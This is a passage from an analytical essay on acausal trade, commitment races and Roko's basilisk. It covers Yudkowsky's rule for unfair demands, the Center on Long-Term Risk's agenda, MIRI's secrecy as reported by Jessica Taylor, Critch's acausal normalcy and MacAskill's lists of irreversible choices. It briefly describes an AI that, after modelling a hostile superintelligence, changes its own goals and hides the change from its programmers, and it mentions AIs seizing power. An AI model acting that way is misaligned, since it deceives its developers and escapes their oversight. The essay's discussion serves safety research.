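Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents who act "like idiots" when somebody appears committed. He proposed accepting an unfair demand just rarely enough to make it unprofitable. If $5 is fair and somebody demands $6, accepting 82 per cent of the time, slightly below the break-even rate of 5/6, gives the demander an average of $4.92, less than the $5 a fair demand would have brought.

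An agent who uses this policy gets $4 when she accepts and nothing otherwise. She averages $3.28, less than the $4 she would get by always accepting. She gains only if other agents foresee her policy and therefore ask for $5.

In general, she should accept a demand for *d* dollars with a probability just below 5/*d*. The $9 demand from the race then succeeds less than 56 per cent of the time and earns slightly less than $5 on average. Committing early no longer helps, because she answers a commitment as she would answer any other demand.

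The rule also makes honest disagreements about fairness less destructive. If A asks for 8 of the 12 units and B thinks 6 is fair, B accepts with a probability just below three-quarters. They fail to agree about a quarter of the time, which is wasteful, but neither has to go to war.

Kokotajlo agreed, and pointed out that an agent who reasons this way is not a consequentialist in his narrow sense. He was less sure that people would build such agents. Anyone who asked the experts for an account of rationality would get causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or standard game theory. In all three, a rational agent makes the best of whatever the other side has already done.

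In another reply, a commenter who was evidently Wei Dai, the inventor of updateless decision theory, doubted that a good solution existed even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer in one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky had described what a solution should look like but had not derived one, and he seems to have conceded the point in a further reply that referred to "some basic structural issue here which I don't know how to resolve".

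### The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which grew out of the Foundational Research Institute, made these questions part of a research programme. Its agenda first appeared under the Effective Altruism Foundation's name. Most of the agenda is about preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, but it has a section on acausal reasoning. The Center developed that section from a draft by Kokotajlo and Johannes Treutlein.

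Decision theories can be compared using a single formula. The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*a* → *o*) × *u*(*o*), where *u* measures how good an outcome is. The arrow's meaning depends on the theory. It stands for causation in causal decision theory, evidence in evidential decision theory, and a link through shared algorithms in functional decision theory.

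The agenda describes a conflict that a real agent cannot avoid when deciding whether to bind itself to a policy. Committing can protect the agent from exploitation, but it has to choose the policy using its current picture of the world, which it may suspect leaves out possibilities it has never thought of. The Center wanted a decision theory for agents in that position and knew of none that allowed possibilities to be added later.

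According to the agenda, AIs might gain or lose so much through distant agents that getting their decision theory right "may be even more important than ensuring that they have the correct goals". The agenda also cites a list by Yudkowsky of the dangers of reasoning about distant agents, and treats them as problems to solve before anyone relies on acausal trade. Yudkowsky had given Roko nearly the opposite advice, which was to stop thinking about the subject.

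According to a footnote, academic philosophers had published little about functional decision theory, and most of what they had published was critical. If philosophers ignored the theory because they thought it was wrong, neither ridicule nor secrecy would be needed to explain their lack of interest. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself does not currently count Oesterheld's kind of cooperation among its research priorities.

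### When it pays not to know

The theory itself gave some researchers a reason for caution. Someone who decides alone can always ignore what she learns, so free information should not make her worse off on average. But it can if other agents base their decisions on what she knows. In the race for $10, B gets $1 because it learned of A's commitment. If B had been unable to learn of it, and A had known this, A would have gained nothing by committing.

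Oesterheld expressed the idea as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". In one of his examples, a player in Hofstadter's game is about to post a card marked C. A postal worker, who is almost never wrong, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. She can now infer hardly anything about their choices from her own, so she changes her answer to D. The others hear similar forecasts and do the same, which is why the forecasts are accurate. They would all have done better to settle on C beforehand and ignore the postal worker.

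Another of his examples allows a calculation. Two agents who reason alike will each control a share of a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. One gets 2 units of value from a portion of strawberry and 1 from vanilla, and the other has the opposite tastes. Each can send itself one portion or send the other agent 1.2 portions. If both flavours are equally likely, the possible policies compare as follows:

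| Policy | Agent who prefers the flavour | Other agent | Average over both flavours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to itself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Both send it to whoever prefers the flavour | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Before they know the flavour, both agents want the policy worth 2.2. If they then learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover would get nothing under that policy and so has good reason to back out. If they learn the flavour before committing, the best they can expect to agree on is sending each other cake, which leaves each 0.4 units worse off on average. They need to stay ignorant of the flavour only until they have committed.

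Oesterheld applied this to his own field. He wrote that research into whether a compromise would benefit one's own values could "in theory" do harm if the researcher had not committed first. He doubted this mattered much in practice, because nobody knows enough about the whole universe to tell who would gain most from the compromise.

Yudkowsky gave similar advice for machines. According to Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an AI that models a hostile superintelligence in detail may conclude that the superintelligence will do something terrible unless the AI changes its own goals and hides the change from its programmers. No known task requires an early AI to think about distant superintelligences, so Yudkowsky suggested designing the first such AI not to think about aliens at all.

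This kind of caution gives an agent a reason not to study a particular counterpart before choosing a policy. It is much narrower than the ban because it gives no reason to avoid studying commitments in general, and an agent who knows nothing about them is likely to choose a bad policy. It also has nothing to do with ridicule or frightened readers, and would make sense even if nobody had heard of Roko. Kokotajlo suggested that an AI might keep reasoning about mathematics while postponing any thought about what exploitative agents might do. *Open-minded updatelessness* describes another approach, in which an agent may revise its plan after discovering possibilities it had never considered.

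### Warnings, private work and secrecy

Researchers were also cautious in more ordinary ways, and few gave the basilisk as the reason. Kokotajlo began his post with a note describing its contents as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", which warned readers of his low confidence rather than of any danger.

Treutlein took longer to publish. He had asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for objections to Oesterheld's idea while he was building a model of it, and the Center's agenda cited a 2019 version of his work. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which treats the problem as bargaining between agents who are unsure of one another's values, appeared in 2023. The delay of about four years might reflect caution, but unfinished work and other commitments are at least as likely.

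Secrecy about AI in general had other causes. Conjecture, an AI safety company, limited its information hazard policy to knowledge that could make AI more capable, and explicitly excluded risks to anyone's reputation.

The best-known account of secrecy at MIRI is by Jessica Taylor, who did research there from 2015 to 2017. She wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that many of her colleagues had worked on secret projects and that MIRI had told researchers not to ask one another about their work. An executive would put people in touch if their projects were similar. She linked the policy to a growing belief among MIRI's leaders that human-level AI might arrive soon. People discouraged her from publishing a forecast of when it would arrive, saying that open discussion would make it arrive sooner. She did not attribute any of this to the basilisk.

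She did mention it in a second post, *Occupational Infohazards*. She wrote that MIRI's leaders were considering mathematical models of agents who make binding commitments in advance and extort one another, a generalisation of throwing the steering wheel out of the window in the game of chicken. They regarded the details as an information hazard and did not intend to share them, "in line with Eliezer's strong negative reaction" to Roko's post.

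This is the most direct evidence from the period that the basilisk and the secrecy were connected, but Taylor described only a resemblance between two reactions. She did not report that anyone at MIRI gave Roko's post as the reason. The leaders could have had the strategic reason in mind, or could simply have feared helping somebody extort others. Taylor also wrote four years after she left, about a period that ended in a psychotic break, to which she believed the secrecy had contributed. A critic in LessWrong's *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* thought many of her claims were "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", though this was a general complaint and did not deny what she wrote about the models.

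Taylor opened the second post with a warning about mental health problems and "terrifying thought experiments", mainly because readers might want to avoid following the thoughts of people who had become suicidal. She also described how secrecy had spread beyond research. Ziz LaSota had made her promise not to repeat what she knew about the death of someone in their wider circle, because the information was supposedly hazardous. The circumstances included precommitment and extortion, and Taylor pointed out that Yudkowsky's reaction to the basilisk had made such ideas famous as hazards. She thought LaSota was doing what the community's leaders generally asked of people, whether or not they would have approved of this promise. She later came to believe that calling the information a hazard was helping to cover up how the person had died.

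Taylor wrote that thinking about extreme threats was part of her job. If her account of the models is right, MIRI's leaders were working on acausal commitments and keeping the results to themselves, while researchers elsewhere, including those at the Center on Long-Term Risk, worked on the same problem without knowing what MIRI had already found.

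## Open discussion of acausal commitments since 2023

According to Taylor, MIRI's leaders treated their models of extortion as an information hazard. In March 2023 Andrew Critch, who had proved theorems about when agents of this kind can cooperate, published *Acausal normalcy*, in which he wrote that he did not believe any powerful information hazard about acausal trade would survive clear and careful reasoning.

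A few people had told Critch that the subject had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He accepted this but blamed others' framing of the subject, which concentrated on the worst trades imaginable instead of asking which trades would be normal or healthy. His claim allows for weak hazards and for distress among people who reason carelessly, so it is compatible with the nightmares of 2010. But it conflicts with Yudkowsky's rule that experts should keep quiet, because if Critch is right, careful discussion is the remedy.

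### Norms instead of trades

Critch thought the usual story about acausal trade, in which two civilisations simulate each other until they reach a bargain, was misleading. Simulating a civilisation takes a lot of computation, and reasoning about what its members would agree to takes less. Critch also thought that there may be a great many civilisations, so it makes more sense to produce what most of them value than to bargain with one at a time.

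Critch thought these civilisations could also agree on rules, and that some might promote a rule by refusing certain kinds of trade. On this view, a blackmailer has to take into account a whole society that may have reasons to discourage blackmail, and a person who worries about one imaginary AI is ignoring the rest of that society.

He guessed that many of the shared norms would be about respecting boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a garden or a national border. "Get my consent before entering my home" seems a deeper rule than "follow this season's fashions", and he thought this was because it protects a boundary. By the same reasoning, aliens should get humanity's consent before they visit Earth. He compared the search for such norms to moral philosophy, which people have practised for thousands of years without frightening themselves very much.

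Critch did not expect AIs to discover these norms and obey them automatically, since humans often treat one another badly even when they know better. He still considered AI safety a priority.

### Payor's lemma

If one civilisation decides by simulating another, and the other does the same, neither simulation ever finishes. Critch's way around this uses a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement "every civilisation keeps the norm", and let □*x* mean that there is a proof of *x*. Suppose every civilisation follows the policy of keeping the norm if it can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. In symbols, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. The lemma then gives *x* in six steps:

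1. If *x* is true, the statement "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true" must be true as well, since its conclusion is true.
2. Anyone who has a proof of *x* can therefore turn it into a proof of that longer statement.
3. Under the policy, a proof of the longer statement is enough to make everyone keep the norm.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if *x* is provable, then *x* is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 are a proof of the longer statement, so it is provable.
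6. By the policy, everyone keeps the norm.

Nobody had to simulate anybody, or assume at the start that the others would cooperate. The reasoning looks circular, but it ends.

The lemma assumes that every civilisation follows the policy, and each would have to know that the others do. It also works for any *x*, including "every civilisation gives in to blackmail". It shows how distant agents might settle on a norm without communicating, but gives no reason to expect a good one.

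A reviewer on LessWrong thought Critch's post was a good contribution overall, and agreed that abstract reasoning would usually replace simulation. But the reviewer was "very much unconvinced" that proofs were the right model, partly because searching for them is intractable. A program that tries every string of 100 binary digits has more than 10³⁰ to check, and a proof about a real civilisation would surely be much longer. The reviewer added that nobody knows a natural way to extend these results far beyond simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma.

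The reviewer also doubted that the norms would look much like human ethics. Human moral philosophy probably reflects biases peculiar to humans and to life on Earth, while the shared norms would depend on unknown conditions across the universe. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals, and there would then be a norm against them that humans have never suspected.

The norms might not protect humans either. A very powerful agent has less to fear from others, so it has less reason to be nice to them. Other civilisations might not consider humans advanced enough to count, or might already have classed them as defectors because of how humans treat animals. These objections seem strong to me. They make Critch's picture of a broadly kind acausal society look more like a hope than a prediction, but they don't weaken his case against fixating on one blackmailer.

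### Nguyen's list of other priorities

If nobody knows what the norms are, it matters how an AI would reason about them. In 2024 Chi Nguyen published a list of things to work on besides keeping AI under human control, some of which might be at least as important. Nguyen's outlook included "taking extremely speculative things like acausal cooperation very seriously". According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Nguyen, one of the judges, had come to work mainly on the decision theories of AIs.

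Several items on the list have nothing acausal about them, such as making AIs less spiteful and keeping them away from malevolent people. Another is to guard against wording mistakes, such as asking an AI never to do anything humanity would "approve" of instead of "disapprove" of. But Nguyen also worried that an AI might learn too much before making an agreement.

Oesterheld's example of the two cake lovers had already shown how learning more can spoil a bargain. Nguyen added the case of someone who secretly learns that she will lose her money and then joins a scheme for sharing losses. In ordinary life her partner might never notice. Nguyen thought such cheating would be very hard to hide in acausal cooperation, presumably because a partner who can predict her decision can often predict whether she found out beforehand. People might therefore ruin some agreements just by asking a powerful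 AI questions out of curiosity.

The list also covers hasty commitments, which can make bargaining fail before anyone has thought the problem through. One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal. An AI that runs a hospital might come to care about a worthless statue, so that anyone threatening the AI would target the statue instead of the patients. If bargaining broke down, only the statue would be harmed. The other side has to be sure that the AI will bargain over the statue as it would have over the patients, since otherwise it has no reason to threaten the statue instead.

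Nguyen thought an AI's decision theory might have to be right early on, because later choices could depend on it. But people barely understood acausal interactions and did not know which decision theory was correct, or whether any was. Nguyen therefore preferred to make AIs better at reasoning about the subject rather than train them to hold a particular view.

### Wisdom before irreversible decisions

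Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, asked what being better at such reasoning would involve. In *Clarifying 'wisdom'*, DiGiovanni (2025) imagined two copies of an AI that does what its developers intended, is extremely capable and faces no urgent danger. The copies wonder what to do about acausal trade and agree to do whatever is best for the values they serve, according to the most reasonable decision theory and probabilities. They then have to work out what that means.

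One copy of an AI asks another how likely it is that distant superintelligences that value pointy shapes make decisions the way the copies do. The second copy answers 0.213. It trusts its method because the method has worked before, but nobody will ever be able to check this estimate, since the superintelligences are permanently out of reach. The copies consider consulting an idealised version of their developers' opinions from 2030, but they also don't know what "idealised" means.

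DiGiovanni used the term "wisdom concepts" for ideas that help define what a catastrophic mistake is but have no clear objective test. He surveyed eight areas, including decision theory, the standards for rational belief, and how to act when unaware of some possibilities. Most of his examples involve acausal trade because, he explained, it was the high-stakes case he knew best.

Some hope that all mature superintelligences will arrive at the same decision theory and then cooperate, as two copies of the same agent would in the prisoner's dilemma. DiGiovanni pointed out that agents with limited computing power can accept the same theory and still follow different procedures. The link between their decisions depends on those procedures, so a shared theory may not be enough for cooperation.

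### How open-minded a commitment can be

In 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed open-minded updatelessness, which is meant to let an agent commit early without being stuck with its early ignorance. If the agent learns which way a coin fell, it keeps to its original policy, as any updateless agent would. But if it discovers a possibility it had never considered, or a better principle for setting its initial probabilities, it switches to the policy that would have looked best if it had known this from the start.

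In DiGiovanni's example, Alice is bargaining with Bob and wants to avoid a conflict. She has not heard of Yudkowsky's rule for unfair demands, so she commits to accepting any offer above 20 per cent. If they are dividing $10 and Bob knows this, he can offer her $2.01. Under Yudkowsky's rule, with $5 as the fair share, she would accept that offer slightly less than 63 per cent of the time. Bob would then average just under $5, so he would do better to offer her half. An open-minded Alice can adopt the rule when she hears of it, and gains if Bob foresees this, whereas a closed-minded Alice keeps accepting $2.01.

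An agent can also define open-mindedness too narrowly. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its original self would have wanted. It defines this wise version as having the AI's current hypotheses, method of setting initial probabilities and view of what the world is made of. At this point the AI is a Bayesian, so it gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives.

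Later the AI decides that Bayesianism is not the whole truth about rational belief, and stops thinking in terms of initial probabilities. But it is still committed to doing what its wise Bayesian self would have wanted. It has locked itself into a theory it no longer fully accepts, when it only meant to make its promise clear.

DiGiovanni suggested allowing any revision that a maximally wise version of the agent would endorse, but he did not know how to specify that version. A looser definition would weaken commitments, because distant agents can rely on a commitment only if they can predict how its maker will revise it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* expresses doubt that even the 2023 proposal works.

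The same post contains an example of a commitment that an agent cannot escape, adapted from one by the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right-hand box. If it had predicted that she would take the left-hand box, it would have left that box empty. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases.

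Before she sees the boxes, committing to the left-hand one gives her a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while committing to the right-hand one makes hours of cleaning almost certain. The left-hand box is therefore the better commitment unless death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. Once she sees the bomb in the left-hand box, the commitment still requires her to take that box. MacAskill considers this a decisive objection to functional decision theory. Open-minded updatelessness would not save her, because she knew from the start that there might be a bomb, so seeing it does not make her aware of a new possibility.

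### Why later AIs may not be able to settle it

Many of these decisions aren't urgent, but DiGiovanni objected to leaving them to later, wiser AIs. He argued that somebody has to build the first AIs in the chain, and that those AIs' attitudes will influence how their successors think. He described the danger as "garbage in, garbage out". Developers can test whether an AI is good at tasks with checkable answers and whether it tries to seize power, but an AI could pass both kinds of test and still have attitudes to probability or decision theory that its developers would reject after reflection.

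Leaving the questions to a large population of simulated humans would not avoid the problem, because somebody would have to choose which humans to simulate. Competition could also favour philosophical views for reasons unrelated to their merit.

In a separate comment, DiGiovanni suggested that the case against delegating philosophy to AIs might be stronger if there is no correct way to do it. AIs with different starting points might all eventually find the correct answers if there are any, but otherwise the result may depend entirely on where the AIs start.

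*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead recommends that early AIs be "smart but not wise". They would do careful reasoning that people can check, while people kept relying on their own moral intuitions. An AI that makes all the important decisions would come later, if at all, once people were very confident in it. This would keep humans in charge for longer, but it gives them no guidance on acausal trade, and their intuitions about distant superintelligences are unlikely to be reliable.

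DiGiovanni wanted developers to clarify the concepts enough to avoid a bad start, but not to settle every question now, which would risk locking in their own mistakes. He left open how much work the clarification would take. His argument seems right, but it does not show that an hour spent on acausal trade is worth more than one spent preventing AIs from seizing power, and he did not claim that it was.

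### LessWrong's advice to frightened readers

While these writers discussed future AIs, LessWrong's moderators were still dealing with people who feared the basilisk. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), the moderator Raemon reported that a new user with such worries turned up about once a month. Other users would explain why the threat didn't work, and the newcomer would ask about a case they had not covered. Raemon suspected that many of these people were caught in a loop of anxiety that further argument prolonged.

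The moderator recommended sleep, exercise, conversations with friends and, if necessary, a therapist, but admitted to not knowing what worked. The post, which was the kind of rebuttal that moderators had once deleted, also reprinted Yudkowsky's 2014 explanation and a long extract from Critch.

Raemon reported knowing about 100 people who took acausal trade seriously and were calm about it. This is one person's estimate, but it counts against the popular idea that anyone who understands the subject ends up terrified. But Critch's framing did not comfort everyone. One reader who had been thinking about acausal extortion for about ten months found it "a bit more scary" that agents might interact by reasoning instead of by simulation.

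Another commenter agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried about what happens after AI is developed". The usual reassurance, that no human knows enough about a superintelligence for extortion to work, would not apply between two superintelligences. Raemon hesitated to send anxious newcomers towards that problem, and compared thinking about it to texting a former partner at two in the morning, which is best put off until one no longer badly wants to do it.

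### Miller's case for mentioning the basilisk

Two months before Raemon's post, the economist James Miller had stopped treating the basilisk as a hazard. His *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, 2023) is a letter giving a future AI reasons to preserve humanity. In the discussion, a reader asked why the letter mentioned the basilisk, which people often considered dangerous, instead of a less risky form of acausal trade.

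Miller replied that the letter mentioned both, and that treating the basilisk as an information hazard and ignoring it might once have been a good idea, but "that is no longer possible so the marginal cost of mentioning it seems tiny". The argument is sound for an idea that has already been in a hit television series, since one more mention adds few new readers. It does not cover a new, unpublished variant, which was what Yudkowsky had said he feared.

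Miller did find acausal trade hard to write about, but for a different reason. The letter was meant to be understandable to many people, and few people understand acausal trade.

### A defence of the basilisk in 2026

In April 2026 a LessWrong user published *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* (Horosphere, 2026), which makes the kind of argument that the moderators had once banned. Horosphere replaced the benevolent AI with one that simply wants to exist. Roko had used the threat as a reason not to build such an AI, but Horosphere concluded that someone already caught up in the argument would rationally try to speed up AI progress. Bensinger had complained in 2015 that nobody could name a person who used the basilisk in this way, and Horosphere was now an example.

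Horosphere had asked other users for a decisive counterargument some months earlier and was not satisfied with the answers. Interstice had replied that so many possible AIs would compete to influence people that nobody could make an informed decision to obey one. Tailcalled argued that an AI with ordinary goals has a reason to make acausal deals only from the moment it adopts the policy. This resembles Soares and Fallenstein's finding that a CDT agent that improves itself still ignores predictions based on its older code. An AI of that kind would not punish people for choices they made before it existed, though one that started out with a different decision theory might.

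Horosphere also answered Yudkowsky's point about knowledge, arguing that a person need not understand a whole superintelligence, only the simple reasoning that leads it to punish. The objection about bluffing applies to this argument as it does to Roko's version. Horosphere conceded that an AI following evidential decision theory might bluff, but thought that other theories would tie the AI's decision to the human's reasoning. This reply assumes the link that is in dispute.

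The complaint in the post is that LessWrong's users agree that the basilisk fails but disagree about why. This is true, but it is weak evidence for the basilisk, since people can have different good reasons for rejecting the same argument.

Readers gave the post a score of −8 but did not treat it as forbidden. Horosphere quoted one reader who called the subject "a dreary topic" and thought worrying about it was a bad use of time for anyone but a professional decision theorist. The same reader thought that studying such scenarios might advance more basic subjects, which gave "the field of Basilisk Studies some justification". Horosphere later withdrew many comments and wrote that another post had persuaded them to take down most of their submissions.

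In the same exchange, Horosphere wrote that the basilisk would keep them from contributing to alignment even if they were able to. One person's case does not show a trend, but it is a more direct example of the basilisk discouraging useful work than anything in the stories about Roko. Horosphere's fear came from the argument itself, not from ridicule or a moderator's ban.

### How readers received the other posts

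Votes on LessWrong suggest that readers disliked Horosphere's argument more than the subject. By April 2026, about three dozen posts and comments had linked to *Acausal normalcy*, at least five of them that year. The highest-scoring, a February 2024 post about the limits of updatelessness, had 142 points. Raemon's post initially scored so low that Raemon wondered what was wrong with it, but it eventually reached 42 points.

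Critics mostly argued about the content. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* is a guide to Oesterheld's proposal, which was later renamed evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). One commenter voted against the post for "lack of epistemic humility", because they saw no good reason to give up causal decision theory and did not think thought experiments could provide one. Someone with that view has a reason to ignore acausal trade even if they have never heard of Roko.

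The discussion under *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* was also open. A commenter who was evidently Wei Dai objected to calling good commitments irrational, because he wanted to win the argument over what "rational" means. Another reader did ask for a warning, because the post invites people to bind themselves to a general policy on the count of three. Part of this reader's mind had started trying to obey, while another part was "screaming very loudly" that obeying without thinking would be stupid. A third reader wondered whether they had just committed to demanding $9 out of every $10.

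DiGiovanni's post got at least 30 points on LessWrong, where one commenter called it a good checklist of things the site's users already thought about. DiGiovanni agreed, except about unawareness and alternatives to Bayesianism, which he thought people had severely neglected. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the only comment still visible is an automatically generated summary.

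## Whether the episode kept acausal commitments off lists of irreversible choices

By 2026 people were discussing acausal commitments openly on LessWrong, but readers of some prominent lists of irreversible choices would hardly learn that the subject exists. Perhaps the basilisk is to blame. That explanation combines four claims:

1. Acausal commitments belong on such lists.
2. Prominent lists omit them.
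3. Something discouraged people from analysing them seriously.
4. The basilisk episode was part of what discouraged them.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, serious analysis might be rare for reasons unrelated to Roko, and an author who knows the analysis well might still leave acausal commitments off a list.

### Whether acausal commitments belong on the lists

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI capable of doing research could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. People would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, with little time for each. The paper calls a development behind such decisions a "grand challenge" if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. The scale runs from immediate, painless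 human extinction to a civilisation of perfectly moral people working together.

Acausal commitments could pass this test on fairly modest assumptions. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that acausal interactions matter at all, there is then a 10 per cent chance that careful handling would prevent a bad commitment, and that commitment would otherwise reduce the future's value by 10 per cent. Multiplying the three gives an expected benefit from careful handling of 0.1 per cent of the future's value.

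These figures are guesses, and someone who is certain that CDT is correct would put the first at zero. At the other extreme, according to a funding proposal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, humanity could lose all its resources by handling acausal interactions badly. If the loss is total, the chance that these interactions matter need only be 1 per cent, though this reasoning has the same weakness as Pascal's wager.

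MacAskill sets a stricter test in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, which also published the list of grand challenges. He looks for events that could easily have gone differently, have effects lasting for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and affect the value of the future in ways people can predict.

An AI's acausal commitment could meet the first two conditions. In one of MacAskill's examples, a dominant government builds an AI to enforce a constitution, stores copies of it in several places, and reloads the original to check that later versions still have its goal. This could preserve the constitution indefinitely. If the original AI had bound itself never to give in to distant blackmailers, or always to give in, the procedure could preserve that policy too.

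The condition about prediction is harder to meet, because it is unclear which commitments would do good. Committing early helps both agents in Oesterheld's cake example, but it can ruin both in Kokotajlo's race. There is therefore a good case for listing acausal commitments as irreversible choices, but a weaker case for listing them as things to promote or prevent. For now, the safest recommendation would be to avoid making them by accident.

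### What three lists contain

MacAskill and Moorhouse's list covers AI takeover, new weapons, concentrated power, ways to lock in values, the rights of digital minds, the settlement of space, competitive pressures, damage to public reasoning, and the chance to share enormous wealth. They add a category for developments nobody has thought of yet. The word "acausal" does not appear. Decision theory appears once, named with quantum gravity, consciousness and ethics as subjects that people do not fully understand. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that breakthroughs in these subjects could overturn how people think about everything else on the list.

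The list does include some commitments closely related to acausal ones, under the item "commitment technology". Two countries could build AIs that verifiably enforce a treaty, perhaps forever, even if both countries came to regret it. A country could also bind itself alone, for example to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if retaliating hurt it too. Kokotajlo worried about commitments of this kind, but also about commitments towards agents whom nobody can contact.

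Another item, "blackmail technology", resembles Roko's scenario. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse say a blackmailer might one day threaten to harm a simulated copy of the victim or the victim's loved ones, or to create new digital beings and make them suffer. Elsewhere they suggest that digital people might need a legal right not to be tortured, "especially as a tool for blackmail". The torture of simulated people is among the best-known parts of the basilisk story, but they do not mention the basilisk. Their blackmailer can tell the victim about the threat, so this is not acausal blackmail.

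MacAskill published two more lists in August 2025. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes seven mechanisms that could fix the course of the future, such as immortality, the design of new beings, and people's ability to edit their own beliefs and preferences. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* names eight developments that need research, including commitment technology, space settlement, and global governance. MacAskill adds that he has almost certainly missed crucial areas.

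| List | Closest items | Decision theory in the main text |
|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Commitment technology, blackmail technology | Named once, as a subject people do not fully understand |
| *Persistent Path-Dependence* | Institutions run by AI, self-modification | None |
| *How to Make the Future Better* | Commitment technology, temporary commitments | One argument for cooperating |

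MacAskill addresses his argument for cooperating to people who seek power because they think they would use it more responsibly than others. He replies that someone who did not know which person she would turn out to be would want to increase the total available to everyone, not one person's share. He thinks people should often act as if they were in that position, and calls this a decision-theoretic argument. It resembles the reasoning of an updateless agent, so MacAskill is using something close to acausal reasoning to advise people. However, he does not list the commitments that an AI might make by reasoning in the same way.

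MacAskill and Moorhouse apply a similar idea to governments. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. The winner would have no reason to share afterwards, so they would have to bind themselves while the result is still uncertain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues more generally that some good deals depend on shared uncertainty and would be lost if people put off every binding agreement until after long reflection. Oesterheld's cake lovers have the same problem, but governments can talk to each other and sign a treaty.

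Leaving out the acausal version could have practical consequences. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. MacAskill quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every constitution and every law naturally expired after 19 years. An expiry date seems sensible for a space treaty, since nobody yet knows what the right rules are.

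If an AI's resolution to ignore distant blackmailers expires after 20 years, a blackmailer who predicts this can target whoever is in charge in year 21. But an expiry date would also end a foolish acausal commitment. Anyone who listed both kinds of commitment would have to work out when an expiry date helps.

All three lists come from one organisation and one year, and MacAskill wrote or co-wrote each, so they are weak evidence about what other authors do. Nguyen's 2024 list and DiGiovanni's 2025 survey both cover acausal interactions, though both authors wrote for readers who already knew the subject. MacAskill's lists include binding commitments and threats but leave out cases in which the parties have no contact.

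### How ridicule or secrecy could have caused the omission

Authors who raise a ridiculed subject risk their credibility. Peter Hurford, a writer on effective altruism, described this risk in 2014 in terms of "weirdness points". He argued that listeners will accept only a few strange ideas from any one person, so advocates should save their points for the ideas that matter most. An author who wants politicians to prepare for engineered pathogens has good reason to leave trade with unreachable aliens out of the paper. The basilisk may have increased the risk, because readers who know the joke may stop taking an author seriously when they see the word "acausal".

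Norms about information hazards could also keep acausal commitments off these lists, even if nobody ridiculed the subject. Researchers who believe that explaining a danger would spread it cannot explain to a list's author why it belongs there. The author then sees no public argument for including it and leaves it out.

If ridicule were the main cause, specialists would talk freely among themselves but say little in front of politicians. If hazard norms were the main cause, specialists would be guarded even on their own forums.

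People have mostly discussed acausal commitments freely since 2023. For example, readers of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have discussed acausal reasons for keeping promises to AIs. One possible reason was that civilisations that keep their promises might not want to trade with humans if humans broke theirs. A commenter replied that it is unclear how a civilisation could separate itself from others like it. On this view, breaking a promise to an early AI is evidence that other civilisations in the same position break theirs too.

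Specialists discuss acausal commitments openly, while MacAskill's lists barely mention them. This fits the prediction about ridicule, but it fits equally well with the subject just being hard to explain to non-specialists.

MacAskill and Moorhouse were willing to sound strange. They calculate that one large aircraft hangar could hold a deadly drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth, and that less than a minute of the sun's energy output could send a small probe to each of 10 billion galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

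This suggests that strangeness alone was not enough to exclude a subject. Hurford's mechanism could still apply, because authors who have already asked readers to accept so much may have no weirdness points left for acausal trade. The footnote about harming simulated people is harder to explain if the authors were avoiding anything that might remind readers of the basilisk, although a strange idea is least likely to put readers off in a footnote.

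### What people have said about their own reasons

The best evidence of a chilling effect would be a researcher who wanted to study acausal commitments but gave up because of the jokes or the hazard norms. The closest evidence for an effect from hazard norms is Taylor's account of MIRI's private models of extortion. If the account is right, MIRI's leaders did the analysis but the norms kept them from publishing it, and the basilisk may not have been the reason.

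None of the four people discussed here, the 2010 critic, Oesterheld, Miller and Horosphere, describes giving up the subject because others laughed at it. The critic warned that censorship made the field look like a joke, but this was a prediction. Oesterheld and Miller saw obstacles to reaching an audience, but they blamed the subject itself. Horosphere described the basilisk as an obstacle to useful work because of fear.

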